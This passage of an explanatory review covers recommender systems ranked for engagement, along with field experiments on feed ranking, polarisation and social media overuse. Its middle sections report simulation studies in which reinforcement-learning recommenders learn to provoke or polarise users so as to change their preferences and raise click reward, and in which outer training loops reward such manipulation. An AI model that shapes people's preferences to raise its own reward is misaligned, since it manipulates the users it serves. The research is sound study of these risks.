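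An extra recommendation can harm the user in this model. If the platform shows the cat video beside the science show, the user picks the cat video and their enrichment drops from 5 to 2. In a conventional model, the extra option could not hurt, because the user would ignore it unless it was better.

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's content was better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks, an engagement reward, did more good than ranking by ratings because it kept users away from something worse. The researchers also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but had to simulate the clicks. In every test the users chose according to the paper's own formula, so the results show that the method works if people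 behave as the model assumes, which is the main thing in doubt. The model also suits video sites better than social media feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule a choice?

Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that anyone designing a recommender has to choose which of the user's two selves it serves. Ranking by engagement serves the impulsive one, so it isn't a neutral default. They suggest letting people choose at the outset between a system based on engagement and one based on enrichment, and predict that people would always choose enrichment.

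That prediction depends on when they ask. The reflective self chooses at the outset, but the same person might answer differently at eleven at night with a video playing. It is also debatable whether the reflective self should have the final say. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but people's considered plans can reflect snobbery or other people's tastes. Someone who plans to watch documentaries and then enjoys a comedy may have learned something about their own taste.

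The objection is strong against a platform that works out what is good for people and shows it to them without saying so, but much weaker against one that asks people what they want from it and lets them change their minds. A platform can also decline to intervene. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a system for suggesting outings should make no suggestion unless the user is likely enough to end up better off. Making no suggestion is harder for a video site, which has to put something at the top of its homepage.

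### What it costs users to steer the system

Users could try to correct the system by refusing tempting videos until it stops recommending them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In this model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The platform maximises engagement and can offer either a tempting item worth $r_a$ to the user or a better one, worth $r_b$, that holds them for less time.

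The hardest case is when the habits of other users make the tempting item the platform's default. The user then has to turn it down completely, giving up $r_a$ now to receive $r_b$ at every later step. If the user discounts each step by $\gamma$, this is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_b}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

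The left-hand side of the second inequality is roughly how many steps ahead the user looks. If the tempting item is worth 80 per cent as much as the better one, the user must look more than 5 steps ahead to resist it; at 95 per cent, more than 20. Users who don't look that far ahead give in and keep getting the tempting item, although in the 95 per cent case they lose little each time.

Steering is easier when users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on YouTube's "Not interested" button. If the tempting item is worth 80 per cent as much as the better one and holds people twice as long, a click whose effort equals a tenth of the better item's value reduces the required horizon from 5 steps to 3.5. Shirali's results are purely theoretical, and assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows their strategies. Both assumptions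 probably make steering look easier than it is.

### Raising the reward by changing the user

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed. A system that plans ahead can also increase its reward by making people easier to please.

Suppose a news site makes 30 recommendations to a reader who clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article irritates the reader and adds 3 percentage points to the chance that they will click on any later left-wing article. Recommending 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. Recommending 10 right-wing articles first gets only 1 click from those 10, but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article to 70 per cent, so 20 left-wing articles then get 14 clicks. A system rewarded for total clicks therefore does better by provoking the reader first, because it gets 15 clicks instead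 of 12.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a situation much like this one. Their system made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources to five types of simulated reader. They built in the polarising effect, citing studies in which people exposed to the other side's views on social media became more partisan. The system used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action.

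With left-wing readers, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their tastes. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for a quarter, and mainly left-wing articles for the rest. With right-wing readers it did the reverse. It could not polarise centrists, and mostly showed them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of reader that were not in its training.

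A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though a mostly harmless one was about as good. The result also suggests that ruling out manipulation would have lowered the reward only slightly, at least in this simulation.

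### Does a short horizon prevent this?

The obvious remedy is to set the discount factor to zero, so that the system gains nothing from a user's future clicks. In the example, it would then recommend left-wing articles from the start. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this is enough. They used a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate", and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

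| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, much as provoking a reader loses clicks now and brings more later. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should always defect. Defecting is the safe behaviour here because it means the learner isn't giving up reward now to change its future circumstances.

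Simple policy-gradient learners with a discount factor of zero almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but the outer loop tended to copy those whose earlier choices had put them in a good position.

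This happened even when selection followed every single step, so that it could not optimise over any longer period. According to the researchers, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it is receiving the benefit when the outer loop measures its score. The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. In three out of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

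Companies run something like an outer loop when they use A/B tests to choose between recommenders. If each user stays in one arm of a test for several weeks, a version that makes people easier to please will score better and may win, even if it predicts only the next click. This is an inference from how the tests work, and Krueger and colleagues did not study it.

In a toy news recommender, users became more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top, and less loyal if it didn't interest them. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests more and sped up changes in which users stayed. One safeguard moved learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier choices. It worked in a small game but failed in the recommender.

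A short horizon removes one incentive for the system to change people, but it doesn't create an incentive to leave them as they are. In the toy recommender, users' interests drifted under the ordinary learner too. A short horizon can also leave users worse off, as when it favoured the absorbing stream over the tutorial.

These experiments changed only simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their work is little guide to how tampering would appear on a real platform, and neither study shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change people in order to raise its reward. YouTube's live test of SlateQ found that looking further ahead increased engagement, but that doesn't show whether users' tastes changed.

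Proving that a recommender exploits user tampering would be difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as doing so if it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can train a recommender under that condition except in simulation. A change in users' tastes isn't enough evidence, because tastes change for many reasons and a recommender can alter them by accident.

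### By which preferences should the outcome be judged?

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared two recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. One had no restraint on changing them, while the other paid a penalty for doing so. The researchers scored both by three different sets of preferences:

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
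|---|---|---|
| Those that users developed under that recommender | **7.49** | 5.28 |
| Those that users had at the start | −0.08 | **6.21** |
| Those that users would have developed under random recommendations | −1.09 | **4.57** |

The recommender without a penalty is the better of the two if we judge by users' new preferences, but worse than useless if we judge by their original ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states this problem formally. It replaces the usual reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences at the time. The same action with the same result can then be good under $\theta$ and bad under a later $\theta'$. The paper argues that when preferences can change, existing methods of training AI systems to do what people want may systematically reward questionable influence.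 This would apply to chatbots trained on approval as well as to feeds.

Judging a system by people's original preferences guards against manipulation, but it also counts education as a loss. Someone who starts out bored by jazz and comes to love it has gained something that their earlier self would not have recognised. In practice, as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, a system tied to a user's old preferences will keep recommending articles that match them even after the user has independently become interested in politics.

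Judging by later preferences has the opposite fault. A reader whom the system has turned into an angry partisan may be delighted with a feed full of outrage. If only later satisfaction counted, the best policy would be to give people whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy.

We need to define "anyway" before we can treat the preferences someone would have developed anyway as a fair compromise. Random recommendations shape people too, and so do friends, newspapers and advertisers when there is no recommender.

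Another approach is to consider how the change came about. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. Someone persuaded by evidence can usually learn exactly how they were persuaded and still be content with the result. The reader in the earlier example would probably feel differently if they learned that the site had shown them ten irritating articles to make them click on others. This seems to me the most promising test, but it can fail, because a system that can change what people want may also change which kinds of influence they will accept.

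A designer can act before settling which standard is right. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalised recommender scored at least 4.57 by every standard, while the other's scores ranged from −1.09 to 7.49. A range that wide is a good reason to investigate. But insisting that recommendations do well by every standard would rule out some changes that people would later have been grateful for, such as the acquired love of jazz.

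## What changes when a social media feed is ranked for something else?

Changes to real feeds give better evidence than simulations, which can't settle how people respond to a new objective. Some platforms have changed their own ranking, and researchers have changed it for volunteers by using a browser extension, a small program that rearranges a page before the user sees it. Facebook made one of the largest changes by a platform in January 2018.

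### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that started conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

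The company still needed something it could count. Its staff built a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, in little more than a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It gave points for each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

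Hagey and Horwitz give different values for replies to invitations but agree on the rest. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five or so different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and three significant comments, while an article about immigration gets 10 likes and eight significant comments from friends who are arguing. An insult counts as much as a message of congratulation, so the photo scores 190 and the article 250. If the people arguing are strangers, the multiplier reduces the article's score to 75, which is below the photo's, but it doesn't reduce the score when friends argue.

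Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Some of the weights drew on experiments that tested which feedback led people to post more.

The change worked at first by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

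Publishers and politicians had meanwhile worked out what the feed rewarded. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn to say that divisive posts were spreading widely while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher then looked at links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers, and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

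All these people had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a negative campaign may want to say that Facebook forced it to. Politics was also becoming more bitter for other reasons, as in Spain after the clashes over Catalan independence in 2017. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from the company's own data, which makes the complaints more credible. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula heavily favoured.

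One proposed remedy was to weaken a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, doing this for posts about health and civic life reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg resisted extending it to all other posts. According to an internal memo, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

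So MSI had become both the reward and the test for any replacement, as watch time had at YouTube. A change that reduced hostile arguments would tend to fail the test, because those arguments earned MSI points.

### The weight of the angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook reasoned, as Nieman Lab (2021) also reports, that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests that the post made a stronger impression. Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often.

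In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. In 2020 it cut the weight of every reaction again, to 1.5 likes, and that September it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The company adjusted several other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement.

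This change probably had so little effect on engagement because angry reactions were rare compared with likes. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added up to only about 3 per cent as many points as the likes. But they were concentrated on particular posts, which they could push up the feed.

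Facebook's public reply was about political division in general. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz. In a 2021 statement that CBS News published as *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, the company added that polarisation had been growing in the United States since long before Facebook existed, and was falling in other countries where use of the site had increased. These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for political hostility as a whole, but they don't address the narrower claim in its own researchers' memos that the new weights encouraged angrier posts.

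*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) offers a theory of how the change could also have made users more hostile. In its model, an article's popularity is its number of clicks plus $\eta$ (eta) times its number of likes and shares. People with extreme views are more likely to like and share things. Suppose a moderate article gets 60 clicks and 3 likes, while an extreme one gets 40 clicks and 20 likes. At $\eta = 1$, the moderate article leads by 63 to 60. At $\eta = 5$, the extreme one leads by 140 to 75, and its higher position then brings it more clicks.

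They also compared survey answers in Italy and the United States from before and after the 2018 change. People who relied on the internet for political news, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to hold extreme positions than people who did not. They also became more hostile to the other side, which political scientists call affective polarisation. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is uncertain because Italy held a general election two months after the announcement, and the campaign may have affected people who follow politics online differently from those who don't.

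### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. Comparing one year with another can't isolate the effect of the ranking, because the news and the users change too.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, which became X that July. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. They judged what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged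 whether it attacked the author's political opponents.

| Share of political tweets that | Chronological feed | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| expressed hostility to political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

After reading the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. The ranking showed them more tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did. On this evidence, the trouble was more with which opposing views people met than with the "filter bubbles" many people worry about, in which nobody meets an opposing view.

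Overall, users slightly preferred Twitter's selection to the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets to those Twitter selected, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking that increased engagement also selected political tweets that users said they liked less.

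One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets that each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before, and the feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

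This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side. The simulated feed also drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side, which users might welcome.

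The measured differences may understate the algorithm's effect, because it also influences the chronological feed. People who have learned what Twitter promotes write the same way for their followers, and users follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. On the other hand, feeling worse about opponents just after reading a tweet doesn't necessarily mean disliking them more a month later.

### Hiding toxic posts

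If hostile posts hold attention, hiding them should reduce engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the summer of 2022. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket. For six weeks, a browser extension used by 742 people scored each post and comment for toxicity, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it was. For a randomly chosen group of them, it hid everything that at least one in five people would probably call toxic.

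People in that group spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day and saw fewer advertisements. The effects were weaker on Twitter and weakest on YouTube. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit, so a platform that hides toxic content may lose users to competitors. The group's own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written themselves. This suggests that hiding toxic content from everyone would have a larger effect than hiding it from one person.

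People did not necessarily enjoy the toxic posts or lose something when they disappeared. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts again, to measure whether the posts made them better or worse off. The results were mixed, and some of the toxic posts left people worse off.

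In a later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from some of 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. But symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse, by 0.15 standard deviations on standard questionnaires, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Another group, from whom the extension hid the same proportion of posts at random, showed no such change, so gaps in the feed can't explain the result.

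Loneliness rose too, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think this is the main reason for the decline. Some of the rude posts came from friends, or were part of arguments that people cared about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships.

The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Previous experiments found that people who gave up Facebook felt slightly better, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. It would be surprising if removing only the toxic posts made people feel worse by a larger amount than that, though both results could be true if Facebook harms people in other ways, such as by making them envious. If the result holds up, a platform might do better to label toxic posts from friends and let users decide whether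 to open them.

### The 2020 election trials

The largest challenge to the idea that ranking makes people hostile comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. One gave some users a chronological feed, and another removed reshared posts.

According to Germano and colleagues' summary, both experiments changed how people used Facebook. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's usual ranking led people to spend more time on the site, like more posts and see more from sources that shared their politics. Without reshares, people spent less time on the site and clicked on partisan news less often. After three months, neither experiment had detectably changed political attitudes, including affective polarisation.

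A related trial reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, and this too left attitudes unchanged.

These results are evidence against the simple explanation that engagement ranking makes people partisan by showing them partisan posts, and that a different feed reverses this within a few months. But none of these experiments specifically targeted hostile posts. A chronological feed shows whatever people have posted recently, and in the Twitter audit 38 per cent of the political tweets in that feed still expressed hostility to opponents. Removing reshares or like-minded sources removes many harmless posts along with the hostile ones.

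### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. They used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment began.

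The trial took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days of normal use, an extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the page, reducing exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, increasing exposure by 23 per cent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

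| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals only just exclude zero, so either effect alone would be weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants didn't notice any difference in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

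Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The comparison shows how large the changes are, but not how long they last. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness had changed by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while people were reading the feed, but neither showed a significant change in the final survey.

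Time spent, sessions, likes and reshares did not change significantly in the trial. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranking could therefore promote hostile posts simply by promoting political posts, a third of which were hostile.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether such effects last or occur elsewhere. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. The trial included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

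| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
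| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on topics of interest to the user, from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. All five estimates were reductions, but the trial wasn't precise enough to show which ranker was best. Even the two bridging rankers were statistically indistinguishable, although only one had a significant effect.

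In the Challenge, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi's team found on X, but that figure measures only the rise in warmth towards opponents. Part of the 1.5-point fall came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 points.

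People also trusted others in general slightly more, by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not change. Knowledge of the news did not change either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news, so it is unclear how the ranker that added news reduced polarisation. Reported experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow and may have shown them things they found unpleasant. The ranker that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on reported experiences, so reducing polarisation did not always worsen people's experience.

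Daily time spent fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's ranking had already maximised time spent, no alternative could have increased it. The rise suggests that X could have had a less polarising feed without losing desktop use, although one ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X.

The Challenge is the most thorough trial so far, but its result on polarisation is not secure by itself. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. Even if none had changed, and they were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. The fall in polarisation passed only that test, while the changes in reported experiences and in time on X passed a stricter 1 per cent test. The earlier trial on X makes the polarisation finding more believable, because a different team using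 a different ranking found a change in the same direction.

### Why the results differ

The size of the change to the feed explains some of the differences. Switching from Twitter's ranking to a chronological one cut the share of hostile political tweets from 46 to 38 per cent, whereas Piccardi's extension removed 91 per cent of them from view. An experiment with the smaller change could easily miss an effect that one with the larger change would find. But size can't explain all of the differences, because adding 23 per cent more hostile posts changed people's feelings about as much as removing most of them did. Either the added posts were unusually provocative, or the true effects differ and the trial was too small to show it.

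The platform matters too, though perhaps less than it seems. Piccardi's team recruited only people who had a reasonable amount of politics in their feeds on X, and about a third of the posts they saw were political, so effects might be larger there than on Facebook or Instagram. But Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that switched people on X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarisation, the same result as with a chronological feed on Facebook. This suggests that what replaces the engagement ranking matters more than the platform.

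Attitudes may need longer than three months to change, which would help to explain the null results from 2020. They may also shift at first and then revert as people get used to a new feed, in which case a one-week trial exaggerates the lasting effect. The Challenge suggests that a small effect can last for months, since the final survey came in January 2025 and users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, though the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

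Browser extensions also work only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Somebody in the Challenge could see a calmer feed on their computer and the usual one on their phone, which probably makes the measured effects too small. This limitation can't explain the null results from 2020, because Meta changed those feeds itself, without an extension. The volunteers were unusual as well. In the Challenge, 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all were willing to let researchers record what they saw.

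A simpler explanation for the differences in engagement is that people may leave sooner when part of a conversation is missing than when the feed offers them something else to read. The 2022 experiment hid toxic posts and comments, and reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9 per cent. Piccardi's extension only moved posts down, where a determined reader could still find them, and the Challenge either reordered posts or replaced them.

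None of these trials could measure how creators would respond. A politician gains nothing by writing more politely for a few thousand volunteers, so the supply of posts stays the same. When Facebook changed the ranking for everybody in 2018, political parties said they had rewritten their posts to suit it. If creators account for much of the harm, an experiment on individual users will underestimate what a different ranking could achieve. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of their rankers.

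That is plausible but not certain, because creators would also learn to exploit the new ranking. A classifier that rewards compassion and personal stories might end up promoting attacks on the other party that open with a touching story about one of that party's victims. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and track what people posted as well as what they read. Facebook has done something close to this. Metz reports that by the end of September 2018 it had identified 11 countries where it relied less on MSI and recommended more video, although its purpose was to keep people using the site.

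## Do engagement rewards cause compulsive use?

A feed that keeps people on a site longer may just be giving them more of what they enjoy. People who call social media addictive are usually making three claims: that people use it more than they wish to, that ranking for engagement causes this, and that the result is an addiction or a mental illness. There is good evidence of overuse, at least for adults. There is much less evidence that ranking causes it, and researchers disagree about whether to call it addiction.

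### Do people use social media more than they want to?

*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of smartphone users felt they overused their phones and 60 per cent wanted to change their habits. But people can say this without being willing to act on it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) looked at what people would do about their overuse.

In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then gave some participants a time-limit tool and offered some a cash bonus, choosing each group at random and independently of the other.

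The tool let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Someone who already used an app exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set such a limit. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, yet 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and were still using those limits in the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access.

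The bonus paid $2.50 for every hour by which people cut their use over three weeks. If using social media today makes people want it more tomorrow, the reduction should partly outlast the payments, and it did:

| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

Allcott and colleagues define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, where self-control problems mean using more than one would have chosen in advance. A habit need not be bad, as with daily piano practice. But habit compounds a lack of self-control, because extra use today leads to more use tomorrow.

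This is why their estimate of the long-run effect is larger than the effect of the time limits. They calculate that without self-control problems, people would eventually use these apps 48 minutes less per day, a fall of 31 per cent. A rough way to get from 22 minutes to 48 is to suppose that each minute cut now removes another 0.54 minutes later, which removes more in turn:

$$22 + 22(0.54) + 22(0.54)^2 + \dots = \frac{22}{1 - 0.54} \approx 48$$

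The 31 per cent therefore depends on a model of how habits build up and fade, while the 22 minutes is a direct measurement. The 22 minutes might still be higher than it would be in ordinary life, because the surveys guided people to set limits that matched their own ideal. The participants had also answered an advertisement during a pandemic, before short videos became so common. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

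Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones.

### What happens when people cut down?

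If people are overusing social media, they should feel better when they use less of it. Several experiments have tested this by paying people to deactivate their accounts and comparing them with people who carried on. The policy brief gives these results next to those of the bonus and the time limits:

| Change | Duration | Rise in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for using less | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
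| Time-limit tool | up to 6 weeks | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Deactivating Facebook | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Deactivating Facebook or Instagram | 5 extra weeks | about 0.05 |

A rise of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. In the bonus group, most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

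These experiments may understate the benefit of a wider change, because each participant left while their friends stayed. The brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but use it anyway, because leaving alone means missing out. Someone in that position uses social media more than they would like without any problem with self-control. But participants knew they had cut down, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

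People who overuse social media may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's value to its users, beyond anything they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### Does ranking for engagement cause the overuse?

Experiments with time limits or deactivation cannot show whether engagement rewards cause compulsive use, because they remove the ranked feed together with infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and messages from friends. The 31 per cent figure also includes time in web browsers, which do not rank content themselves.

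Few studies separate the effect of the ranking from that of the rest of the product. The closest are the 2020 election trials, in which a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook while other features stayed the same. But this doesn't show whether people were glad to spend less time there.

Allcott and colleagues propose a useful distinction. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase use. Suppose that a platform assigned users at random to two rankings, kept scrolling, autoplay and notifications the same, and asked or observed how much time each group wanted to spend:

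| Ranking | Minutes spent | Minutes wanted | Unwanted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| By some other objective | 90 | 85 | 5 |

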